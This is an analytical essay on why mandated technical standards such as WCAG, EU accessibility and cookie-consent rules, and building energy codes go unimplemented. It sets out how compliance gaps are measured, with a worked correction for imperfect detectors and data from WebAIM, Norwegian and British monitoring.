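# Why legally mandated technical standards go unimplemented, and what that predicts for AI safety rules

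## From a law to a working standard

In 2026, 95.9% of the home pages of the million most popular websites had at least one accessibility error that software could detect (Ott, 2026). Typical errors are text too pale to read against its background, or an image without the written description that a blind visitor's screen reader needs. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, runs the test. Its software counts only failures that it can identify with high reliability, so the true rate must be higher (WebAIM, 2025). The test checks pages against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which are public and free. Accessibility laws in the United States and the European Union rely on WCAG, and many of the million websites fall under one of those laws.

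A technical standard, such as WCAG, is a written specification of what a product, building or website must do, precise enough to test against. A mandate is a law or rule that requires a regulated party, such as a company, city government or builder, to meet a standard. The compliance gap is the share of regulated parties, or of their products, that still don't meet the standard after the deadline. Laws on artificial intelligence have begun to take the same form. They require companies to test, document and disclose, and leave much of the detail to standards that other bodies will write. Older mandates provide a good deal of evidence about whether companies will comply.

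### The chain from statute to sanction

A legislature's vote changes a website or a building only if six things are in place: a statute, a technical standard, a deadline, a regulated party able to act, a compliance check and a penalty. One American rule on government websites has had problems with most of these, so it is a useful case to follow.

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 forbids state and local governments to discriminate against people with disabilities in their services. Congress wrote it before the public web existed, and it contains no test for a web page. The Department of Justice had to write one, and its *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) lists the steps: a first notice in 2010, a second in 2016, the withdrawal of both in 2017, a new proposal in 2023 and a final rule in April 2024. Disability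 organisations argued for years that title II already required accessible websites. They may well have been right in law, but the ban on discrimination gave a city's web team no specific criteria for testing a page.

The 2024 rule supplied the technical standard by adopting WCAG 2.1 at level AA, the middle of the guidelines' three levels. Standards can still arrive late, be vague, or change while organizations are trying to meet them. In 2019 the European Union adopted the European Accessibility Act, which covers many consumer products and services, and its requirements have applied since 28 June 2025. The supporting standard, EN 301 549, already existed, but according to Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) the first version written with the Act in mind came out on 2 September 2026, fourteen months after the Act began to apply. That version gains legal force only when the European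 Commission cites it in the Official Journal, which the authority expects on 16 December 2026. The delay probably does only modest harm, because the 2021 version that companies use in the meantime already incorporates WCAG 2.1.

In the United States, the Department of Justice's rule incorporates a fixed WCAG text from 2018, so its requirements do not change. The department acknowledges that the text is fixed, but it now objects that the standard is changeable because the text links to explanatory pages that their publisher can edit at any time, and because the official copy carries a banner describing it as outdated. The links and banner do cause confusion, which is a real burden for a small town without a lawyer who knows the field.

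The deadlines have also moved. The rule gave governments serving 50,000 or more people until 24 April 2026, and gave smaller ones and special districts (single-purpose local bodies) until 26 April 2027. On 20 April 2026, four days before the earlier date, the department moved both back by about a year, saying it had overestimated the staff and technology available to these governments. Accessibility organisations had objected in advance that a delay would penalise the institutions that had done the work. The department replied that a delay penalises nobody and merely relieves those who have been unable to comply. That is a fair account of the rule's text, but it leaves out the delay's effect on how seriously everyone else takes the next deadline. The rule's content may change too. The National Association of Counties' *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements*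 (2026) reports that the department plans to explore ways to lower the cost of compliance.

Even when the deadline is firm, the organisations that must comply may lack the staff or expertise. The US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy told the government that small local governments have few staff with the necessary expertise. An education association surveyed 60 of its members and found that many school districts would probably have to hire staff. Some organisations don't have to comply at all. The European Accessibility Act, for example, exempts service providers with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million.

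Both laws also excuse a regulated party where compliance would impose too heavy a burden or fundamentally alter the service, and both let that party make the initial judgement. In the United States, the head of the public body, or a designee, writes a statement of reasons. In the EU, the company documents its assessment, keeps it for five years, tells the authority that it is relying on the exception, and provides a copy on request. Officials can't easily tell an honest assessment from a self-serving one without reading it closely.

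The regulated party often does not make the product that has to comply. A town buys its website from a vendor, and a shop uses a ready-made cookie banner. These suppliers are intermediaries, meaning that their products or default settings determine whether many regulated parties comply. The legal duty still falls on the town and the shop, which may not know how the product works.

Someone must then check compliance. Web pages are unusually easy to check because anyone with a browser can test them without the owner's cooperation. But software finds only some of the failures, and WebAIM warns that a page with no detected errors may still fall short of WCAG. Other duties are nearly impossible to check from outside. For example, nobody can tell from a company's home page whether it deletes old customer records.

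The last link is the sanction. Under title II, a private plaintiff can sue, win a court order to fix the website and recover attorney's fees. A regulated party that weighs costs should consider the expected penalty, which is the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size. A fine of €20 million that falls on one company in ten thousand has an expected value of €2,000, less than many companies would spend on a consultant. But people do not always calculate this way, and fear can temporarily substitute for enforcement. In *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) think that panic over fines probably explains why websites rushed to install cookie banners around 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The law on cookies had hardly changed, and regulators did little about online tracking in the years that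 followed.

### Four regimes

Several laws govern web accessibility, and they share one family of standards. Title II of the ADA covers state and local governments, as just described. Title III covers businesses open to the public. The 2017 withdrawal included the notice that covered these businesses, and they still have no federal technical standard for their websites, so plaintiffs and courts commonly use WCAG. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy, build and use technology that meets WCAG 2.0 at level AA. Agencies largely check their own compliance, and a member of the public can complain to the agency or go to court. The European Accessibility Act applies directly to private companies, including online shops, consumer banks, e-book sellers and makers of ticket machines. Each member state names the authorities that check compliance and follow up complaints,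 and sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Consumers and associations can also bring cases. Until June 2030, service providers may keep using products they already had, and member states may let them keep older self-service terminals for up to 20 years after the machines entered use.

Cookie consent rests on two European laws. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002, as amended in 2009, requires a website to obtain consent before it stores information on a visitor's device or reads it back, as tracking cookies do, unless the service strictly needs that storage. The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement, so neither a pre-ticked box nor continued browsing counts. There is no single technical standard beyond that definition. National regulators, in most countries the data protection authority (DPA) that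 also enforces the GDPR, issue conflicting guidance. Nouwens and colleagues report that the French DPA treats closing a banner as a refusal and the Swedish one does not, while the Danish DPA regards a green "accept" button as an impermissible nudge and few of its counterparts express any view on colour. The same regulators check compliance, and national law sets the penalties. Many website owners never read the guidance, because they buy a consent management platform (CMP), off-the-shelf software that supplies the banner.

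The GDPR's wider duties apply to nearly every organisation that handles personal data in the EU, from dental practices to search engines. An organisation needs a legal ground for using the data. It must tell people what it does with their data, answer their requests to see or erase it, keep it secure, report serious breaches, keep records of its processing and assess the impact of risky projects before they start. Here too there is no technical standard in the strict sense. The regulation requires security measures "appropriate" to the risk, and the organisation initially decides what that means. DPAs investigate complaints and open their own cases. The maximum fine for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can claim compensation in court.

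Building codes work differently, at least in the United States. The International Code Council, a private association, publishes model codes, and states and localities adopt them into law, often with amendments. The owner is responsible for complying and relies on architects, engineers and contractors to do so. Before work starts, the owner needs a permit. Officials review the plans, and inspectors visit during construction and again just before anyone moves in. *Compliance and Enforcement Basics*, from the US Department of Energy, describes this sequence for energy codes. If the building passes, the local authority issues a certificate of occupancy, without which nobody may lawfully use it. A rule like this, which keeps a product out of use or off the market until an authority approves it, is a gate. Officials can also stop work or impose fines, but owners usually have more to lose from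 a finished building that earns no rent. A gate depends on the people who enforce it, however, and the department notes that some local jurisdictions lack the resources to support enforcement. State agencies often take over in rural areas that have no code officials.

### Design, result or document

Rules also differ in what they prescribe, and this affects how easily anyone can check them. For a new house in Minnesota, the basic route of the 2021 International Energy Conservation Code includes design, result and document rules. The design rule requires attic insulation rated R-60, a measure of resistance to heat flow, and an inspector can read the rating off the label. The result rule limits air leakage to three changes of indoor air an hour while a fan holds the house at a test pressure of 50 pascals. The builder may seal the house in any way that works, but somebody has to run the test.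 The document rule requires the builder to post a certificate inside the house listing the insulation ratings and the test results. It belongs to a wider class of rules that prescribe a procedure or a piece of paper.

Each kind of rule has its own weakness. A builder can satisfy a design rule and still produce a cold house, for example by crushing good insulation into too small a space, and the rule becomes outdated as better materials appear. Result rules come closest to what the legislature wanted, but they require a test that costs money and a competent tester. Document rules are the cheapest to check and the easiest to satisfy without doing the work. An inspector can see the certificate on the wall and still know nothing about the attic. This is called paper compliance, where the regulated party produces the document, notice or banner without the conduct it is supposed to reflect. An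 association of schools raised a similar worry about the American web rule, warning the Department of Justice that tight deadlines could push districts into "procedural box-checking".

Most mandates mix the three. WCAG consists largely of result rules. Software can test some of them, such as the rule that ordinary text must contrast with its background by a ratio of at least 4.5 to 1. Others need a person, since software can spot a missing image description far more easily than a useless one. The GDPR relies heavily on documents. A DPA can request a company's processing records and get them the same week, but it has to investigate to find out whether the company's engineers follow them.

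The European Accessibility Act uses all three at once. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the Act as outcome-focused, with harmonised European standards supplying the detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers, which gives companies a strong reason to treat its clauses as a design to copy. The Act also requires documents. Manufacturers must draw up a declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark, and service providers must publish an explanation of how their service meets the requirements. A missing declaration is itself a violation, so a manufacturer can break the Act even if blind customers use its product without difficulty. If the paperwork is in order, an unusable product won't be caught until somebody tests it.

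## How to measure whether a standard is being followed

A test shows whether one product meets a standard, but a compliance gap describes thousands of products, most of which nobody has examined. Anyone publishing a figure for the gap has to decide which products to include, what counts as passing and how far to trust the test. Those decisions can change the figure by tens of percentage points even if nobody's behaviour changes.

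### The procedure

Measuring compliance starts with four definitions. The unit is the thing that passes or fails, such as a page, a website, a building or a company. The population is every unit the compliance figure covers. The pass mark is the result a unit needs to count as compliant, and the date is when testers checked the units. WebAIM's 2025 survey of home pages specifies all four. It excludes pages that returned an error, had almost no content or carried thousands of links to a single site. A page passes if testing detects no WCAG failure, and the data come from February 2025.

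The measured rate of compliance depends heavily on whether the unit is a page or a whole site. A shop's home page can conform while its checkout is unusable for anyone who can't use a mouse. If each page of a 200-page site had a 99% chance of conforming, independently of the others, only about 13% of such sites would conform throughout.

The timing of an inspection causes more trouble for buildings. *An Approach to Assessing Potential Energy Cost Savings* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes visits to nine new offices in the north-western United States, where a single visit couldn't check everything. Once people had moved in, the window labels showing thermal performance were gone and the finished walls hid the insulation. A week or two before opening, contractors often hadn't set the heating and lighting controls yet.

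The next step is to choose a sample. For websites, W3C, the consortium that publishes WCAG, tells evaluators in its *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* (2026) to define the scope, explore the product, pick a representative sample, evaluate it and report. A good result on the sample doesn't justify claiming that the whole site conforms, a point that Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) also take from the methodology in *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*.

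Buildings are harder to sample because somebody has to let the researchers in. Recruiters for the office study spent about 135 hours contacting 121 candidates and secured nine, and owners who agree to an inspection may well differ from those who don't. *Beyond Compliance*, by Cohan, Williams and colleagues, describes a larger study of new houses by the US Department of Energy (DOE). Its teams contacted builders in random order, though builders could still refuse, and aimed for 63 observations of each important item in each state. They visited each house only once, because builders who knew researchers were coming back might take more care.

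The last steps are to correct for errors in the test and to report a range, which missing data alone can produce. In the nine offices, 289 checks applied. The auditors could complete 271 of them, and 202 passed, a rate of 74.5%. The rate would be 70% if the 18 missing checks had all failed and 76% if they had all passed. The real uncertainty is wider, because the auditors assumed that builders had followed the plans wherever an item was hidden.

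### Passing every item or most of them

Suppose a standard has 50 requirements and 98% of products meet each one. If failures are independent, about 36% of products (0.98^50) meet all 50. An analyst could truthfully report either 98% compliance or a 64% compliance gap from the same data. Fifty requirements is realistic, since WCAG 2.1 has 50 criteria at levels A and AA combined.

Failures on different requirements are rarely independent. A careless web team probably fails several together, which raises the share of products that pass every requirement for a given average score. An average of 98% across 50 requirements could mean that 2% of products fail everything and the rest pass everything, or that every product fails exactly one requirement and none complies in full. The average therefore reveals little about full compliance unless the publisher also reports how failures cluster. The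 nine offices met between 62% and 91% of their checks, and none met all of them. A pass mark of 60% would have counted all nine as compliant.

The law usually requires a site to meet every item in the standard, which can be a harsh test for a large site that changes hourly. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* acknowledges this problem, but warns that failures under the present model are likely to be real barriers for disabled people. The group writing the next version of the guidelines, WCAG 3.0, has been told to design a new way of judging conformance. Some researchers deliberately test only a few minimum conditions, as in studies of cookie banners. This is sensible if they disclose it, because a banner that fails the minimum certainly fails the full rule.

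### Tests that cover only part of a standard

WebAIM's checking software, WAVE, covers 13 of the 86 criteria across WCAG's three levels, according to research that *InterA11y* (2026) reviews. Widely used automated checkers together covered about a sixth of the criteria. A page that meets every criterion also meets the ones the software covers, so the share of pages that pass an automated test is an upper bound on compliance if there are no false alarms. In 2026 that bound was 4.1% for the million home pages. The true share could be far lower, and running the same software again would not show how much lower.

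Deque, a company that sells accessibility testing, objects to judging software by the number of criteria it covers. Its *Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* found that automated tests detected problems under only 16 of the 50 criteria, but that these made up 57% of the nearly 300,000 individual problems in the company's audits. The 57% figure is a reasonable guide to how much repair work software can identify, but not to compliance, because a single undetected failure makes a page non-compliant.

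The 57% also depends on how Deque counts problems. It counts a fault in a shared page header once, however many pages display it, and 12% of the problems fall under a criterion about well-formed code that WCAG has since retired. *What Does X% of Issues Mean?* (Roselli, 2022) reproduces a slide that gives the figure as 31% without that criterion. That seems wrong, because removing the criterion from both the automated count and the total in Deque's table leaves 138,105 of 260,470 problems, or 53%.

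### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Software that tests for violations makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of violating products that it flags, and its specificity is the share of compliant products that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged rate mixes real violations with false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

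**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to language models that grade other models' answers, and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The formula works for any yes-or-no test, including a compliance test.

In an invented example, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 60% of products. The true rate of violation is (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.85, or about 65%. As a check, if 647 of 1,000 products violate the rule, the detector flags 582 of them and 18 of the 353 compliant ones, for a total of 600.

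The raw figure is too low in this example because violations are so common that the detector's misses outnumber its false alarms. When violations are rare, false alarms outnumber misses and the raw figure is too high. If only 2% of products broke the rule, the same detector would flag nearly 7%. The two kinds of error cancel out when a third of products are in violation.

People have to estimate a detector's sensitivity and specificity by checking some products by hand, and a small hand-checked set adds uncertainty. Suppose the 60% came from 1,000 products, and the error rates came from hand-checking 100 violators and 100 compliant products. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would then run from about 59% to 71%. Hand-checking more products would narrow it more than testing a million by machine, which would narrow it only to about 60% to 70%.

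The correction can also break down. If the flagged rate is lower than the detector's false-alarm rate, the formula returns a negative number. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the detector is barely better than chance, and small errors in either one change the result greatly (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). The formula also assumes that the detector makes mistakes at the same rate on the hand-checked products as on the rest, which is doubtful if, say, the hand-checked pages are simpler.

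Real detectors are often much worse than the invented one. Mishra and colleagues compared two of them with expert audits of 24 pages from scholarly websites. The experts had reported failures in 78 of 250 pairs of a page and a WCAG criterion, or 31%. Deque's rule-based checker, axe-core, found 36% of those failures, and 90% of its flags matched the experts' findings. AI agents that operated each page as a user would found 86% of the failures, but only 56% of their flags matched. Those percentages imply that axe-core would have reported a failure rate of about 12% and the agents about 48% for the same pages.

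Even the experts' 31% is uncertain, because Mishra and colleagues counted a criterion as met whenever the audit report didn't mention it. They acknowledge that an auditor may not have tested it on that page, so some of the agents' apparent false alarms could be real failures.

### A population that nobody can list

Unlike in the cases above, outsiders often can't tell which organisations a law covers, because it exempts some or applies only to those that use a particular product. For example, the European Accessibility Act's exemption for the smallest service providers depends on staff numbers and finances, which a home page doesn't show.

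Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers test 1,000 online shops and 700 fail. They know that 300 shops are exempt but not which ones. If all the exempt shops are among the failures, 400 of the 700 covered shops are in breach, a compliance gap of 57%. If the exempt shops are the 300 that passed, the gap is 100%. Better testing software would not narrow that range. The problem is worse for New York City's law on bias audits for hiring tools, because outsiders can't tell which employers use a tool that the law covers.

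### From checklist scores to lost energy cost

The measures described so far treat every failure alike, as American energy-code researchers once did. In 2009 Congress asked states to plan for compliance with energy codes in at least 90% of new and renovated building space within eight years. The Department of Energy responded in 2010 with a checklist. Reviewers passed or failed a building on each requirement they could observe, and its score was the percentage it passed.

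Cohan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of checklists with the certificate that builders must post in a new house. Posting it saves no energy, yet it counts as much as the insulation. Researchers had assumed that a low score meant a lot of wasted energy, but nobody had tested the assumption.

Rosenberg and colleagues replaced the score with an estimate of the effect on energy costs. They started with the 396 requirements in the 2012 code, dropped those that didn't affect energy use in small offices in that climate, and grouped the remaining 149 into 63 measures. For each measure, they simulated a model office in conditions ranging from much worse than the code to much better, and calculated the change in the annual energy bill. An auditor on site then only had to record each measure's condition and quantity. For example, a roof that lets through 50% more heat than the code allows adds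 1.5 cents per square foot to the annual bill, so 5,000 square feet of it adds $75.

The two methods ranked the nine offices differently. One office passed 84% of its checks, the second-best score, but lost $246 a year per 1,000 square feet, the second-worst result. Oversized heating and cooling equipment and badly set thermostat schedules accounted for most of that loss. The office with the lowest score, 62%, lost less, at $211. Across the sample, 21% of the checks accounted for 81% of the money lost over the buildings' lives. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors check the items with the most money at stake in every building and rotate through the others. We can't tell what is typical of offices from nine that volunteered, but these results show that a checklist score can mislead.

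Anyone measuring compliance by cost still has to decide how to treat buildings that exceed the code. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only the shortfalls, which shows the savings available from better compliance. The study of houses let good windows offset leaky ducts, which shows whether the code delivered its expected savings. By that measure, the average house did about as well as the code required or better, although many houses failed at least one important requirement.

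Later studies have also measured compliance by lost energy cost savings. *Data Analysis of Energy Code Compliance in Commercial Buildings* (Tyler, Huckett and Hart, 2021) did this for 230 offices and shops, though DOE's *Commercial Energy Code Field Study* cautions that the data were too few for statistical significance. In *Making Sense of Lost Savings* (Zhang, Hackel and colleagues, 2026), none of 50 complex buildings fully met the rules for heating, cooling and lighting controls. Average losses were three times as high in schools and other education buildings as in apartment blocks, a difference that a pass-or-fail measure would have missed because every building would have failed.

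Energy researchers can use the price of energy as a common unit, but web accessibility has no equivalent. A count of problems is a bad substitute because it gives minor and serious problems equal weight. In Deque's audits, pale text made up 30% of all problems. Keyboard traps, which stop a person who navigates by keyboard from leaving part of a page, made up 0.13%, and the automated tests found none of them. One trap can end a visit, while a few pale captions may only be annoying. To weight the problems, someone would have to decide how many captions equal a trap, and the companies being measured would have strong reason to dispute that number. It is probably best to publish the unweighted pass rate alongside any weighted one.

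### Questions to ask of a compliance figure

The publisher's interests deserve a look as well. WebAIM sells accessibility evaluation and training, and BrowserStack, a software-testing company, helped to pay for its 2025 survey. Deque profits if customers think that software catches most problems. DOE promotes energy codes and pays for studies of how well they work. None of this makes the figures wrong, and WebAIM publishes enough detail for a critic to check its method. It does make the choices behind a figure worth checking:

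- What is the unit, and when did the testers examine it?
- Does the law bind every unit in the denominator, and how does the publisher know?
- How did units get into the sample, and how many owners refused?
- Does passing mean meeting every requirement, most of them or a chosen few?
- How much of the standard did the test cover, and what happened to items that nobody could verify?
- How often does the test miss violations or raise false alarms, and who checked by hand?
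- Does the figure count failures or weigh the harm they do?
- Who paid for the work, and does the publisher sell a remedy?

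## Web accessibility: near-universal failure under a clear standard

WebAIM has repeated its survey of a million home pages every year since 2019, which makes it the best record of whether the compliance gap is closing. The share of home pages that failed fell from 97.8% to 95.9% over those seven years, while WCAG stayed free and public and more laws came to rely on it.

Each February, WebAIM's software tests the home pages as a browser would display them, with scripts and styles running. WebAIM chose home pages because they get the most visitors and developer attention, and because research had linked errors on a home page to errors elsewhere on the site. The list of a million sites changes from year to year. The first list came mainly from a ranking by inbound links, and recent lists combine several popularity rankings.

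The table below uses the failure rates Ott compiled and the counts in WebAIM's annual reports. The 2026 element count comes from *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026), a summary by the web agency Agiledrop. An element is one piece of a page's code, such as a heading, an image or a button.

| Year | Home pages failing | Errors per page | Elements per page | Errors per 100 elements |
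|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97.8% | 59.6 | 782 | 7.6 |
| 2021 | 97.4% | 51.4 | 887 | 5.8 |
| 2022 | 96.8% | 50.8 | 955 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 96.3% | 50.0 | 1,050 | 4.8 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 | 1,173 | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 | 1,257 | 4.1 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 | 1,437 | 3.9 |

The failure rate peaked at 98.1% in 2020, then fell for five years before rising in 2026. Ott thinks a statistician would call that rise normal variation. But chance alone can't move a sample of a million pages by a full percentage point, so either the pages got worse or the list of popular sites changed. The average number of errors per page has ranged from 50 to 57 since 2021 with no clear trend, so the 2026 average is bad but not unusual.

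### The same six errors

Six types of error have made up about 96% of the errors the software detects. The first row of the next table shows that 83.9% of home pages in 2026 had at least one piece of text too pale to meet the standard.

| Error | 2019 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text too pale against its background | 85.3% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Image without a written description | 68.0% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
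| Form field without a label | 52.8% | 48.2% | 51.0% |
| Link with no text | 58.1% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Button with no text | 25.0% | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| Page language not stated | 33.1% | 15.8% | below 15.8% |

None of these errors takes a specialist to fix. A developer fixes pale text by changing a colour value, and states the page's language by adding one attribute to the first line of code. The language error has fallen furthest, probably because a site builder's template can set the language once for every page. The 96% partly reflects which errors software can detect. British government testers, who also try each page with a keyboard, most often find that keyboard users can't tell which link or button is selected, and this is usually a small repair too.

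Many pages are close to passing the automated test. In 2025, WebAIM found no errors on 5.2% of pages and five or fewer on 23.4%. Fixing at most five errors per page on nearly one in five pages would therefore have more than quadrupled the pass rate.

Website owners mostly had no reason to notice the failures. A page with unlabelled form fields looks finished to a sighted developer, and sales figures don't show the blind customers who give up on it. In a post about the latest results, WebAIM (2026) similarly says that barriers persist partly because organisations easily overlook their effect on disabled users. This explanation is hard to test, but it fits the pattern of cheap repairs left undone better than a lack of technical knowledge does.

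### Bigger pages

Developers make fewer errors per page element than they used to. The software found 7.6 errors per 100 elements in 2019 and 3.9 in 2026. But the average home page grew by 84% over the same period. If pages had stayed at their 2019 size, the 2026 error rate would have produced about 30 errors per page instead of 56. WebAIM warns that many of the added elements are plain containers, which lower the error rate without making the page easier to use, so this calculation probably overstates the improvement.

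Growth in page size is enough to account for the bad result in 2026, since elements per page rose by 14% in a year and errors by 10%. Agiledrop reports 22.5% growth in a single year, but that is the increase since 2024.

A site's owner often hasn't written the code that fails. In 2025, pages with Google's Doubleclick advertising averaged 67.6 accessibility errors and shops built on Shopify 69.6, while pages made with the site builder Webflow averaged 28.4. These are only correlations, since pages with advertising tend to be complex anyway. Still, a shopkeeper who picks a platform for its payment system also gets the platform's accessibility faults. British testers report that cookie notices, which sites add to comply with privacy law, can cause further errors when they cover the main content.

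Some of the added code was meant to help. ARIA is a set of attributes that tell a screen reader what a custom-built control does, such as that a coloured box opens a menu. The average home page had 133 ARIA attributes in 2026, six times as many as in 2019. Pages with ARIA averaged 59.1 errors, compared with 42 on pages without it. Larger pages use more ARIA, so this doesn't prove that ARIA causes the errors. But in 2025, 35% of the menus marked up with ARIA lacked the code to make them work. A menu that is announced but won't open is worse for a screen reader user than a plain list of links.

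According to Agiledrop, which sells accessibility services, WebAIM's 2026 report suggests that third-party code and "automated or AI-assisted coding practices" likely caused the reversal. Agiledrop also describes a benchmark from the GAAD Foundation, an accessibility charity, that prompts AI models to build web pages, with no mention of accessibility in the prompt, and then tests the code. Some models produced fairly clean pages, while others produced pages with serious failures. If models write much of the web's code, their defaults will affect accessibility the way a site builder's templates do.

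### Private lawsuits

American plaintiffs file thousands of web accessibility lawsuits a year against businesses, and online shops are the most common defendants. Under title III of the ADA, a successful plaintiff gets a court order and attorney's fees but no damages, though some state laws allow them. *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026* (Nakata, 2026) describes three notable decisions from that month. None made new law, and together they showed how much the result depends on where the plaintiff files. Federal courts disagree, for example, about whether the ADA covers a business with no physical premises. A shop may find it cheaper to settle than to go to court to learn what the law requires.

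Shopping sites have barely improved, which suggests that lawsuits are not fixing the sector's accessibility problems. They averaged 71.2 errors per page in 2025, the most of the 29 categories WebAIM compared, and 71 in 2026, according to Retail Focus (2026). They went from 40% to 27% above the overall average only because that average got worse.

This is weak evidence against lawsuits, because the sample includes foreign shops that Americans can't sue, and because shops might have been even less accessible without the threat. A proper test would compare shops that were sued with similar shops that weren't over time. Still, there is reason to expect a small effect. Even if 5,000 lawsuits a year targeted only the 436,000 .com home pages in WebAIM's 2025 sample, they would reach about 1% of them. And nobody retests a site after a lawsuit unless a settlement provides for it.

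### Federal agencies and Section 508

Government pages do better than most. The 1,967 .gov home pages averaged 19.6 errors in 2025, the fewest of any top-level domain WebAIM listed, down from 30.5 in 2019. That is a 36% drop, compared with 14% for all pages. An obvious possible reason is that Section 508 imposes a duty on federal agencies.

However, home pages ending in .edu, which belong mostly to American colleges, also improved by 36%, from 37.1 errors to 23.6. Section 508 doesn't bind colleges, or the states, counties and towns that also use .gov. The cause seems more likely to be something that public institutions and colleges share, perhaps permanent web teams, the risk of discrimination complaints, or the absence of advertising. Section 508 may have contributed, but these figures can't isolate its effect. The average .gov home page still has nearly 20 errors, far from compliance with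 a duty that agencies have had since long before the survey began.

### The rule that didn't take effect

The Department of Justice's 2024 rule for state and local governments would have been the first American test of a precise web standard with a fixed deadline and private enforcement. In April 2026, four days before the deadline, the department postponed it by a year, saying it had overestimated the staff and technology available.

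The Department of Justice used "technology" to mean largely generative AI, which it said could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. That is a reasonable concern about a university's archive of scanned mathematics papers, and a congressman had raised a similar one. It has little to do with the errors that software finds most often, such as hard-to-read text colours, which a web team can fix without AI.

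The department's other main reason was its fear that individuals would sue governments that weren't ready, and even that foreign interests might fund such cases to disrupt American government. With most rules, an agency that thinks a deadline is unrealistic can quietly decline to enforce it. The department noted that it could not do this because Congress had given private people the right to sue. Moving the date was the only way to relieve governments quickly. Private enforcement makes a deadline harder to ignore, but here it also gave everyone who disliked the deadline a reason to press for a new one.

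The department estimated that the delay would save governments $2.8 billion over ten years, in present value. About $1.0 billion of that comes from paying the large initial cost a year later, and the other $1.7 billion comes from avoiding a year of upkeep on accessible websites. The department couldn't estimate what disabled residents lose in that year. Its 2024 analysis of the longer deadlines had estimated average benefits of $4.5 billion a year against costs of $3.2 billion, so by those estimates a year's delay is probably a net loss.

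The health department gave the organisations it funds a similar extra year. On 21 May 2026 the National Federation of the Blind sued both departments in federal court in Maryland (Deque, 2026). According to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw (2026), the federation argues that the delay was arbitrary and that the departments broke the law by skipping public comment before the change. The Department of Justice says it fully expects to apply the rule in April 2027 unless it proposes changes or finds circumstances that suggest further delay.

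### Europe's new act and Norway's older one

Agiledrop is too quick to treat the 2026 survey as a sign that the European Accessibility Act isn't working. WebAIM collected the data in February 2026, eight months after the Act began to apply, from sites all over the world, and many European services can keep using older products until 2030. It is more useful to look at how European sites were doing before the Act applied. In February 2025, four months before that date and six years after the EU adopted the Act, the average home page had 51 errors. Pages ending in .fr had 53.3, .es 58.7, .it 62.2 and .pl 66.1, while German and Dutch pages did slightly better than average. Six years' notice had evidently not put most of these countries ahead of the average.

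Norway has a longer record, with accessibility rules that have bound both private companies and public bodies since July 2014. Its regulator, the Authority for Universal Design of ICT, has carried out audits since 2015 and can order corrections and impose daily fines until the organisation makes them. But the authority's *Norway's Monitoring Report for the EU Web Accessibility Directive (WAD) 2024* (2024) reports that the regular monitoring of public websites required by EU rules had not yet begun. A pilot in late 2024 ran automated tests on 255 public sites, which scored 91 out of 100 on average. Public bodies assessing their own sites reported 82% compliance, probably a lower figure because the self-assessment covers many requirements that the software can't check.

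When the authority does pick a target, it is persistent. In 2025 it inspected HelsaMi, a portal where about 425,000 people in central Norway read their medical records. UsableNet's *Norway's HelsaMi Case* (2025) reports that inspectors found 119 errors, breaking 12 of the 14 legal requirements they checked. When the first deadline passed, 64 errors remained, so the order alone had led the operator to fix a little under half. The authority rated three of the remaining errors as serious and 17 as moderate, and gave the operator until 19 December 2025 to fix the rest or pay 50,000 kroner a day.

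The software came from Epic, a large American supplier of health records systems. The authority criticised Epic but held the Norwegian operator responsible. The authority has since pursued suppliers more directly. Inside Telecom's *Dagbøter for mangel på universell utforming* reports that municipalities and IT suppliers, including makers of school learning tools, had until August to correct errors or face daily fines. When a supplier fixes a learning tool, it fixes it for every school that uses it, so pursuing suppliers is probably a better use of a small inspectorate's time than going from school to school.

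### What happened when Britain retested

The United Kingdom has the best before-and-after data. Regulations from 2018 require public bodies to meet WCAG and to publish a statement of any known failures. A government team tests sites without waiting for complaints, sends each owner a report, allows about 12 weeks for repairs and then retests the reported faults. It sends the results to an equality regulator, with a recommendation on whether to consider enforcement. The process is close to a sweep, in which a regulator tests every member of a defined group and contacts those that fail. The team believes that between 2020 and 2024 it tested the main websites of most public bodies the regulations cover.

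The figures below come from the Central Digital and Data Office's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021* (2021) and the Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024), which covers January 2022 to September 2024. The simplified test uses software and some manual checks on a few pages. The detailed test covers all the relevant WCAG criteria.

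| Group | First test | After contact |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, simplified test, 2022–24 | 1% had no issues | 70% had fixed the issues or would soon |
| Websites, detailed test, 2022–24 | 0 of 52 fully compliant | 26 of 52 had fixed the issues or would soon |
| Mobile apps, 2022–24 | 0 of 21 fully compliant | 12 of 20 had fixed the issues or would soon |
| Complete accessibility statements, 2020–21 | 7% | 80% |
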